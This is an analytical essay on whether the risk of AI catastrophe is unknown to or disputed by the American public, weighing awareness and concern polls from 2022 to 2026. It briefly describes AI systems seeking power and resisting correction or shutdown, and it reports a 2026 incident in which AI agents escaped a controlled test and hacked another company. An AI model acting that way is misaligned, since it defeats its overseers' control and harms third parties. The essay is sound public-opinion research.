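# Is the Risk of AI Catastrophe Controversial or Simply Unknown to the General Public?

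## What would make a risk unknown, and what would make it controversial?

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. The term excludes job losses, fraud and biased algorithms. People who warn of such a catastrophe have long disagreed about whether general audiences already oppose the idea or are new to it. People new to the idea need someone to explain the argument, but those who have already taken a side may see the same explanation as partisan, and pressing them harder could strengthen their opposition.

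The fear of AI catastrophe rests on a chain of claims, each of which critics dispute. Several companies are trying to build systems that plan and act at least as well as people do across most kinds of work. Engineers train these systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their goals, and no one has a dependable way to check that a trained system's goals match what its developers wanted. More money, computing power and influence would help a system achieve almost any goal, and being shut down would hinder it. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, and past some level of capability people might be unable to take that power back. Researchers call this behavior power-seeking. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* builds the case from scratch.

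### Five things that pass for "the public's view"

Claims about what the public thinks of this risk tend to run five things together.

1. Having heard of it. The strict test is unprompted awareness: the share of people who name AI themselves when an interviewer asks an open question about what could end humanity.
2. Believing it, which means thinking that the catastrophe could really happen.
3. Worrying about it. Surveys mostly record belief and worry after the question has already named the catastrophe. The share who then say they are worried, or think the outcome likely, is prompted concern.
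4. Ranking it high. Salience is how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, for instance when they vote.
5. Taking sides on it. Disagreement exists wherever people hold opposing views, whatever groups they belong to. Polarisation is narrower: the opposing views line up with party or ideology, and the gap between the sides grows. In the United States the simplest measure is the party gap, the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it.

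These can easily occur separately. A woman who has never thought of AI as a danger may sincerely say it worries her after a pollster describes the risk. She counts toward prompted concern but not unprompted awareness. Her neighbour may have read three books on the risk and believed them, but still vote based on the cost of rent.

"Unknown" refers to the first item in the list and "controversial" to the last, so they are not opposites. A risk can fall into any of four categories, and the examples here are only rough illustrations.

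| | Little disputed among people with a view | Disputed among people with a view |
|---|---|---|
| Most people know of it | Drunk driving | Climate change in the United States |
| Few people know of it | Radon gas seeping into houses | Sending radio messages to possible alien civilisations |

The risk of AI catastrophe could be like the alien messages, which astronomers argue about and most people don't know about. It would then be controversial among computer scientists and unknown to the general public. It could also be like drunk driving, which most people know about and dislike without arguing over it.

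### Answers from people who have no opinion

A percentage from one survey is not enough to place a risk in that table, because people answer questions about matters they have never considered. The classic evidence comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that the figure for members of Congress would be about eighteen in twenty.

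Converse also found that a person's answer in the first interview predicted the answer in the third just as well as the answer in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have predicted the third better. He found only two simple explanations that fitted. One was that some people deliberately switched sides every two years, which he dismissed as nonsense. The other was that a hard core held perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answered at random. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly when he tested it on the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, and he supposed that a small third group was genuinely changing its mind on those.

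In the model, if a share *s* of the population is stable and the rest answer as if by coin toss, the share giving the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to thirteen in twenty gives *s* = 0.3. On a typical question, then, seven people in ten would be giving what researchers came to call a non-attitude, a survey answer made up on the spot by someone who had no opinion before the interviewer asked.

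Other researchers disputed that number. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the same interviews and rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had real attitudes, because a real attitude can produce varying answers. Christopher Achen blamed the variation on vague questions rather than, as Converse had, on vague thinking by respondents. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, thought both sides had missed something. They used a survey that reached 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June, and asked what came to mind as they dealt with three questions on domestic policy. People who could think aloud before answering made about four substantive comments per issue. Over the two interviews, roughly two-thirds of respondents volunteered reasons on both sides of an issue.

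An unstable answer can come from someone with several conflicting thoughts as well as from someone with none. A man who tells a pollster in May that AI worries him and in June that it doesn't may never have considered the matter. Or he may both hope for new medicines and dread losing control, and answer according to which is on his mind that day. The 1987 questions concerned government services, living standards and aid to Black Americans, on which nearly everyone had something to say. Converse's reading, that unstable answers reflect the lack of a real opinion, is more plausible for a risk people have barely encountered than it was for those topics.

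### Where the sides come from

Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, started from four premises: people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics; they resist a political message only to the extent that they know something about politics; they rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues, and construct a preference as each question comes up; and they base that preference on the ideas most prominent in their minds at that moment. Those ideas come largely from politicians and the media. An elite cue is a signal from politicians or other prominent figures to their followers about which side to take.

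The effect of such cues depends on whether the leaders agree. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of the same book, opens with President Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in 1971. The announcement reversed his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised it. In Zaller's model, this kind of agreement moves the opinions of attentive people in both parties in the same direction. When leaders disagree, the opinions of attentive partisans move apart, and those of the best informed move furthest.

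Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, found strong sorting of this kind among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Of those who did not favour higher taxes on the rich, 73 per cent wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16 per cent of those who did. It is hard to find a principle that links the two issues. Zaller granted that a single survey cannot rule out that these people reasoned their way to both positions from their own values, but following trusted leaders is the simpler explanation.

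The sorting can also happen fast, even among people who know very little. Converse noted that almost the entire American electorate learned in 1960 that the Democratic candidate was Catholic. This affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics, while the more complicated links between class and party had not. To divide the parties, a message about AI catastrophe would only need to tell people which party wants to stop AI systems, without explaining how those systems work.

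Twenty years on, Zaller thought that his book had exaggerated leaders' influence on opinion. Politicians often chose not to fight the public's fear of communism or hatred of taxes. Some opinions also stay latent and don't show up in polls until an event brings them out, so politicians guess at them and adjust their cues to fit. He also drew on work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. Polls could therefore show a real party gap on AI that has almost no effect on how people vote. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, add that only some Republicans and Democrats have polarised, and that those who have did so systematically rather than issue by issue. If that is right, a new issue would most likely divide people by joining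 a set of positions that committed partisans already hold.

### Two towns that split down the middle

Suppose a pollster asks everyone in two towns of 1,000 people whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In each town, 500 say yes and 500 say no, so a newspaper could describe both as divided. In the first town, nobody had ever thought about the question, and each person in effect answered at random. The second town has 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and 450 of the Democrats said yes, compared with 50 of the Republicans.

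Pollsters can distinguish the two towns by interviewing the same people again. In the coin-tossing town, about 500 people give the same answer the second time, and about 250 give the same answer three times in a row by chance, so three identical answers are weak evidence that any one person holds an opinion. In the other town, nearly everyone repeats their first answer. Pollsters can also compare results by party, since the gap between parties is close to zero in the coin-tossing town and 80 points in the other.

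Offering a "don't know" option should also help people without a view to say so, but it is the weakest of these checks because many of them would still give an answer to please the interviewer. In the 2008 survey that Zaller used, generally only 5 to 10 per cent of respondents chose "no opinion", though the issues were prominent and the share was higher among less informed people.

No single check is enough. You would also find no gap between the parties in a town where people had argued about AI for years and each party was split. Steady answers in the repeat interviews would then show that people there disagreed without being polarised.

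### What people expected in 2022 and 2023

The people who first argued about audiences had none of this evidence for AI and had only conversations to go on. Much of the debate took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, an older site with overlapping readers.

*Why does no one care about AI?* (Addy, 2022), posted in August, described the puzzle from a newcomer's perspective. The movement treated AI as perhaps the most pressing problem in the world, and the philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe from it at one in ten over the next century. Yet hardly anyone outside the movement seemed worried. Strangers could understand concern about pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, but they would think someone who brought up AI was insane or had watched too many films. *Alignment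 is hard. Communicating that, might be harder*, posted that September, described a related problem. Ordinary listeners mistook the danger for something familiar, either machines taking jobs, as in the Industrial Revolution, or robots setting cities on fire. The post listed reasons why the real argument is hard to communicate, including its weirdness, the shortage of peer-reviewed work and the long history of people who wrongly believed that theirs was the decisive century.

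The strangers in these accounts who thought the speaker insane had met the idea only as entertainment, if at all, so they were not opponents who had heard the case and had an answer to it. Several people who replied to Addy doubted that strangers react so badly. One asked how many Addy had actually tried telling. Others said that nearly everyone they spoke to found the danger plausible after a decent explanation, then dropped the subject because they could see nothing to do about it. Another pointed out that people could picture a larger disaster from Ebola and Hiroshima, and that there had been nothing comparable for AI. These are anecdotes, and the tellers' acquaintances are not a representative sample, but most of the accounts describe unfamiliarity with the risk.

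The other expectation was based on climate change. When a reader of the September post called its fear of "social havoc" patronising and asked why the public could cope with climate change but not with AI, someone replied that climate change was exactly what worried them, because half of the politicians, at least in the United States, now more or less had to oppose action after the other side had made it a cause. A 2023 LessWrong post warned that forceful argument, overstated certainty and any hint that the listener is stupid could divide the public over AI in the same way. Its author, who had done academic research on cognitive biases, believed that half of the public had grown more sceptical of climate science even as the evidence grew stronger, and blamed motivated reasoning and the social rewards for agreeing with one's friends.

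Yet the same author found laypeople remarkably easy to convince and experts remarkably hard, and thought the public's beliefs about AI were still weak and not divided along party lines. The author was warning about what campaigners could cause, but the author's description of audiences in 2023 agreed with the replies to Addy.

### What would count as evidence

If the idea of AI catastrophe is mostly new to the public, few people should name AI when an interviewer asks what could end humanity. Their answers to direct questions should vary with small changes in wording and from one interview to the next, and many should choose "don't know" when it is offered. Hearing the argument for the first time should change people's views considerably, among both Democrats and Republicans.

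If the risk of AI catastrophe is already controversial, many people should know the argument for it and be able to say why they reject it. They should give the same answers when interviewed again, and hearing the argument again should either leave their views unchanged or drive the two sides further apart. If opinion is polarised by party, the gap between parties should be wide, grow from year to year, and be widest among people who follow politics closely.

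If awareness were high and worry steady, with no gap between the parties, the result would fit neither expectation. If a gap opened only after politicians had taken opposite positions, both camps would have been right, but at different times.

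## How many people think of AI when asked what could end humanity?

The main record of unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival. Since December 2022, it has asked the same open question five times, without mentioning AI. Participants list, from most to least probable, three events that they "believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The observatory counts anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but not those who list only "technology". It says its sample is 300 adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English, and it recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

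| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| Posted by late August 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The share of people who think of AI when asked what could end humanity rose from about one in fourteen to one in three in less than four years. The latest figure predates the widely reported resignations and warnings of September 2026.

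### How firm the rise is

The margins in the table come from the standard formula for a random sample, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share naming AI and *n* is the number of people asked. If 34 per cent of 300 people name AI, the margin is 5.4 points, so the true figure could easily be 29 or 39 per cent.

The change between two surveys is less certain than either figure, because both figures could be off. The last rise, from 24 to 34 per cent, has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, so the rise is probably real.

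The Existential Risk Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness was growing faster than in the previous two years, and perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. The figures suggest faster growth but don't confirm it. The share grew by 9 points in the 20 months between April 2024 and December 2025, a little under half a point a month, and then by 10 points in about eight months, or 1.25 points a month. But if the true rise in those eight months was only 3 points, growth had slowed slightly.

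The early part of the series has a different problem, because the first two surveys were parts of experiments. For the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. They answered the open question, read an article or watched a video about the risk, then answered again. The series uses only the answers from before the article or video. *AI X-risk in the News*, the Observatory's second round, did the same with 350 Americans in seven groups. It reported that the share naming AI had risen from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent and called this growth of 178 per cent. The growth was 78 per cent, since 12.3 is 178 per cent of 6.9.

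The 2022 figure in that comparison combines Dutch and American participants, so the first change in a series about Americans may compare two different populations. This may not matter much. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that the observatory found 19 per cent awareness in the Netherlands and Britain, against 15 per cent in the United States. If awareness was also higher among the Dutch in 2022, the American figure for that year was below 7 per cent and the real rise was steeper.

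### Who signs up for surveys

Prolific is an opt-in panel, so its participants signed up to answer questions online rather than being randomly sampled from the population. The formula for the margin of error can't account for that. A reader of the observatory's first study warned that Prolific's unadjusted participants are quite liberal and quite educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Biden won about 52 per cent of the votes cast for the two men in 2020.

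The political skew alone probably has little effect on the result. If Biden voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to name AI, a sample with 74 per cent Biden voters instead of 52 per cent would inflate the result by about 2 points.

Critics who repeat others' objections should worry more about respondents' familiarity with computers, because people who earn money by answering online questionnaires are probably familiar with AI.

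The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91 per cent of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Those non-users made up a fifth of adults. If few of them are on Prolific, the true national figure for unprompted awareness in August 2026 was lower than 34 per cent, perhaps by several points.

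A skewed panel can still show a trend if the same kinds of people sign up each year. A larger, better-adjusted poll also supports the low starting point. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults, weighted the results to match the population, and found that people rarely picked AI as the most likely threat to human existence. Rethink Priorities (2024) also asked 1,452 British adults an open question very similar to the campaigners' one, so campaigners are not alone in using it.

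The observatory acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that others contradict themselves. It doesn't consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself.

### Knowing the argument and believing it

Even with a perfect sample, the survey would have a more basic problem, because the observatory counts people as unaware of the risk if they don't list AI among three events that could end humanity. A software engineer who has followed the debate for years and thinks the fear of AI catastrophe is nonsense might list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. The observatory would count her as unaware, along with people who have never heard of the idea and people who take the risk seriously but rank it fourth.

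When the Existential Risk Observatory posted its 24 per cent figure, a reader objected that people may know the claim about AI but consider other dangers more likely. The reader added that a place in the top three could mean a serious chance of extinction to one person and a negligible one to another. The observatory agreed with both points but doubted that they made much difference. It replied that most people find human extinction almost absurd, so very few worry about three other causes of extinction that would keep AI out of their top three.

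I don't think that reply works.

The question asks everyone to name three events, whether or not they worry about extinction. Even people who find extinction absurd can answer with nuclear war, climate change and disease, because these are familiar.

The coding can also overstate awareness. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry about AI is losing his job, but he also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Had he written "robots" on the observatory's form, he would have counted as aware, even though the film has little to do with the argument that engineers can't check what goals a trained system has.

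Leave the films aside for a moment. The share who name AI is then the share who know the argument multiplied by the share of those people who rank AI in their top three. Two very different countries would both produce 34 per cent:

- In the first, 40 per cent of people know the argument and 85 per cent of those rank AI in their top three. Most of the public has never met the idea, and those who have mostly accept it.
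- In the second, 85 per cent know the argument and only 40 per cent of those rank AI that high. Nearly everyone has met the idea, and most are unconvinced or fear other things more.

The risk would be largely unknown in the first country and could well be controversial in the second. The observatory's figure can't distinguish the two countries because it counts the informed sceptics who would make the risk controversial as "unaware".

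The same goes for the trend. If 60 per cent of Americans knew the argument in December 2025 and no one else learned of it afterwards, an increase from 40 to 57 per cent in the proportion of those who knew it and ranked AI highly would still raise the share naming AI from 24 to 34 per cent. A summer of news about AI systems misbehaving could plausibly cause that increase by changing the minds of people who had heard the argument but had not been concerned by it.

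The open question is good at filtering out opinions that people make up on the spot. In the first study, Georgiadis also asked participants directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Before they had seen any article or video, their average answer was 13.5 per cent, although only about 7 per cent of them had named AI a moment earlier. Even if everyone who named AI had put the probability at 100 per cent, the rest must have averaged about 7 per cent to produce that result. The Existential Risk Observatory noticed in its own data that many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, without having seen AI as an extinction risk at all. These answers look a lot like Converse's non-attitudes.

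A person who names AI in answer to the open question must therefore know of the danger, find it credible, rank it above most others and remember it unaided. One reader thought that if a quarter of Americans named AI, the work of raising awareness was nearly finished. The observatory disagreed because it thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

### What people say they have heard

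Asking people what they have heard avoids mixing knowledge with belief, but the available surveys mostly ask about something other than catastrophe.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a randomly recruited panel how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. In February and March 2026, 78 per cent answered at least "a moderate amount". In June and July the figure was 76 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Only about one in twenty had heard nothing. The question was about AI in general, so someone who had only seen chatbot advertisements could truthfully say they had heard a lot.

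Annenberg interviewed most of the same people both times, so its survey also allows a version of the repeat-interview test. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.56 for how much they had heard and 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. Random answers would give a correlation near 0, and a perfect relationship would give 1. Most of these people were therefore not answering at random, but many changed their answers even though the totals barely moved. Some had no doubt heard more by July. Others may have no settled idea of what "a moderate amount" means.

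The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) described Americans' broader views of AI as stable between the two surveys. The observatory's figure rose by 10 points over a longer period that included those months. General news about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Either more people were coming to link AI with extinction without changing their broader views of AI, or much of the change came after Annenberg's last interviews on 19 July.

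Far fewer people have heard specific ideas about AI than have heard of AI in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. Just under 47 per cent agreed that they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, although this is among the best-known faults of chatbots. About 66 per cent agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. People can evidently accept an idea they haven't heard discussed, which is another reason not to infer awareness from agreement.

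The Wisconsin survey, conducted in the autumn of 2025, did not ask whether Americans had heard of AI catastrophe, but it did ask what they thought AI systems could do. About 42 per cent agreed that generative AI systems, the kind that produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33 per cent disagreed. The case for AI catastrophe depends on systems doing things that nobody told them to do, so the more common answer conflicts with one of its central premises.

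The poll that comes closest to the subject of catastrophe is a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Anyone who read the coverage closely would probably have learned why the companies were worried. But people could also have followed it as a story about hacking, jobs or competition between companies, and some people tell pollsters they followed news that they only half remember.

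| Survey | When | What it measured | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | Had heard that AI can "hallucinate" | 47% | A fault of chatbots |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Had heard a moderate amount or more | 78% | AI in general |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | Had heard a moderate amount or more | 76% | AI in general |
| Existential Risk Observatory | By late August 2026 | Named AI without a prompt | 34% | Catastrophe |
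| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | Had followed companies' calls for a slowdown | 69% | A response to AI's dangers |

None of these results shows how many people have heard someone argue that AI could wipe out humanity. A pollster could find out by asking the open question first, then asking whether people had heard that claim, and then asking those who had whether they believed it and why. The pollster could then count the software engineer as an informed sceptic.

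### How word of the risk spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the Existential Risk Observatory ran its first survey just as the chatbot was becoming famous. By April 2023, at least 80 per cent of participants in each of the observatory's groups knew of ChatGPT. The articles and videos it tested that month came from outlets including CNN, CNBC, Fox News, *The Economist* and *Time*, so the warning had already reached large audiences across the political spectrum. The observatory thought that coverage following ChatGPT's release might explain the rise from 7 to 12 per cent.

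In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. Elsey and Moss, who polled Americans about the statement for Rethink Priorities, judged that reducing the risk was "still only just surfacing" in public discussion. Wilson later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the statement drew wide media coverage, but that the risk then mostly dropped out of major media conversations.

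The series fits that account. The share naming AI went from 12 per cent in April 2023 to 15 per cent in April 2024, a change small enough to be chance, although samples this size can't rule out a true rise of 8 points. The statement came out between those dates, but its famous signatories and the headlines about it had no clear effect on how many people named AI unprompted eleven months later.

The next survey, in December 2025, found 24 per cent. Three months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who had warned of AI catastrophe for years, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the case to general readers. The book may have contributed, but the observatory had run no survey in the 20 months before December, so its surveys can't separate the book's effect from that of better chatbots or anything else in the news.

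In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into another company. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Annenberg's survey had closed the day before that discovery, so it could not have captured the public's reaction. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested, as a personal impression, that faster progress in AI and what it called the "rogue AI summer" had caused the rise to 34 per cent.

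In September, warnings came from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* all carried the story. Leaders of the companies also called for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed that news.

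No one appears to have published a measure of unprompted awareness taken since then. Later polls named the danger in their questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 73 per cent expressed concern about a threat to human survival. The share who think of AI unprompted very likely rose above 34 per cent during September. It is harder to guess whether it will stay there, because little of the attention from May 2023 was still visible a year later.

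## What do people answer when asked directly about AI and extinction?

By late August 2026, about one in three Americans named AI without being prompted. When pollsters named the danger themselves, they reported figures from 27 to 73 per cent, depending on what they asked and how they counted the answers.

The early figures come from two organisations. In April 2023 YouGov, which polls a large opt-in panel, asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, then asked 1,000 other people a more careful version of the question. That June, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked 2,407 adults whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and how likely they thought extinction was. They recruited on Prolific but adjusted their results to match the population.

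Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* discusses a later poll by Yahoo and YouGov. The Argument, an American magazine, polled registered voters around the start of June 2026. The other polls followed the warnings from inside the AI companies that September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results of one that Public First, a London firm, ran for the news outlet Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and the Quinnipiac University Poll came later that month. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

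| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Elsey and Moss, June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Do you agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
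| Elsey and Moss, June 2023 | Same people | What is the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100? | Mean 26%, median 15%, most common answer about 1% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity one day? | 53% likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
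| CBS News, September 2026 | Adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% "high risk" |

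Only the words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own. The CBS question concerns harm in general, so its result says little about extinction.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Politico's result depends heavily on which levels of risk you count. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", but respondents chose among five levels of risk. The Express Tribune lists the top three, and 72news.ru, a Russian news site, gives the other two.

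| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Very small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | 85% |
| No view (the remainder) | 15% | 100% |

Without the people who called the risk moderate, the headline figure falls from 63 to 37 per cent. Some of them surely take the danger seriously, but "moderate" was the middle answer of five, a comfortable choice for someone who has never thought about the matter and doesn't want to sound alarmed or complacent. Counting everyone who sees even a very small risk would raise the figure to 78 per cent, and Politico's sentence would be just as true, because these people also think that AI *could* destroy humanity.

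The headline figures in the autumn polls range from 33 to 73 per cent, but the range narrows to between 33 and 38 per cent if you count only the strong answers. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned, while the 33 per cent in the ABC poll covers only people who saw a high risk. The match may be partly luck, since being very concerned about something is different from thinking it a high risk. Still, a fair reading for early October 2026 is that about a third of Americans gave a strong answer, and another quarter to a third gave a milder one when a pollster offered it.

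The verb in the question also affects the answers. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. Someone can believe that AI could threaten survival and still expect that it never will. In Britain, YouGov used similarly soft wording in a December poll of 1,287 adults, and 75 per cent said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That poll came before the warnings of September 2026, so Quinnipiac might have got a figure in the seventies without them.

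The 53 per cent in the Yahoo poll is harder to reconcile with The Argument's 27 per cent, because both are shares of people who called the outcome likely. Growing fear can't explain the gap, since the lower figure came later. The Argument polled only registered voters, who are older than adults overall, and older Americans worry less. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30 per cent of those 65 and over. But most adults are registered to vote, so age could account for only a few points. The wording of the outcome probably matters more, because "destroying humanity" may make people think of ruined societies, whereas extinction means that everyone dies.

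Elsey and Moss found that the form of the answer had a large effect. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities had offered a scale in words, and an estimated 66 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June 2023 Elsey and Moss asked for a percentage instead, and half the public gave about 15 per cent or more. If nobody's view had changed, at least 16 people in 100 would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also put its chance at about 15 per cent or more. The two questions may have differed in other ways, such as the period they covered, but Elsey and Moss expected the answers to be very sensitive to the options offered.

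The June answers also allow very different summaries. Elsey and Moss estimated that Americans' answers about the chance of extinction had a mean of 26 per cent and a median of 15 per cent, and that the most common answer was 1 per cent. Ten people answering 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 93 per cent would produce the same three figures. One newspaper could accurately report that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, and another that Americans most often put it at one in a hundred.

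### What "concerned" measures

People can be concerned about an event because they expect it, or because it would be terrible if it happened. A mother who tests her smoke alarm every month is concerned about a fire without expecting one. YouGov doesn't specify which kind of concern it means when it asks how concerned people are about "the possibility" that everyone dies, so someone may answer "very concerned" and mean only that human extinction would be very bad.

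YouGov's second poll of 2023 helps to separate the two, because it asked about both likelihood and concern for nine possible causes of extinction. These six show the pattern:

| Cause | At least somewhat likely to end humanity | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
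| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

People were mostly more concerned about the causes of extinction they thought more likely. An act of God was an exception, which 62 per cent thought likely but only 42 per cent were concerned about, presumably because many believers expect God to end the world and see no reason to fear it. AI ranked slightly higher for concern than for likelihood, coming fifth of the nine causes for concern and seventh for likelihood.

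People can also say they are concerned about everything on a list when they don't have to choose between the items. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction. Only 26 per cent chose a pandemic and 34 per cent chose climate change. In 2023, when people rated each cause separately, 53 per cent were concerned about a pandemic and 52 per cent about climate change.

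Some of the concern may have little to do with extinction. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how they felt about advances in AI, and 47 per cent ticked "concerned". About the same share say they are concerned about AI ending the human race. The two groups may not be the same people, but someone who dislikes where AI is heading can express that by ticking "somewhat concerned" next to almost any outcome a pollster names.

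Concern about survival also does not mean that people accept the usual argument for AI catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist using AI rather than a system that resists being shut down.

Agreement with the CAIS statement is different again, because the statement is about priorities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can consistently agree with it, since a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is worth a lot of effort to prevent. Agreement also differs from worry. Adults under 30 were the most worried about AI in YouGov's poll, yet Elsey and Moss estimated that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to *disagree* with the statement, although a majority still agreed. When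 Elsey and Moss asked whether people "support" the statement rather than agree with it, 58 per cent supported it, while opposition fell from 26 to 22 per cent and the neutral share rose from 12 to 18 per cent.

In the same survey, an estimated 68 per cent of people said that in their daily lives they worried "only a little bit" or not at all about negative effects of any kind from AI.

### Are these real opinions?

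The alien invasion result seems to cast the most doubt on these polls. If a quarter of Americans call even that likely, perhaps a quarter will say yes to anything, and only the other 19 points of AI's 44 reflect what people believe about AI.

In the same poll, only 10 per cent of respondents were concerned about all nine causes, so at most 10 per cent could have been saying yes to everything. Another 15 per cent were concerned about aliens but not about every other cause. Some of them may have answered at random, as if tossing a coin. People who did that would say they were concerned about aliens half the time, so they could have made up at most 30 per cent of the sample.

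In the worst case, where nobody sincerely fears aliens, 10 per cent of respondents said yes to everything and 30 per cent picked yes or no at random. Together they account for 25 of the 46 percentage points of concern about AI. The other 21 points came from the remaining 60 per cent of the sample, so about 35 per cent of the people who were paying attention were still concerned about AI ending humanity.

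But the alien question only identifies careless respondents. A careful respondent who has never thought about AI can still dismiss aliens, because she already has a view about them. She might then make up an answer about AI, and this test would not detect that her answer is a non-attitude.

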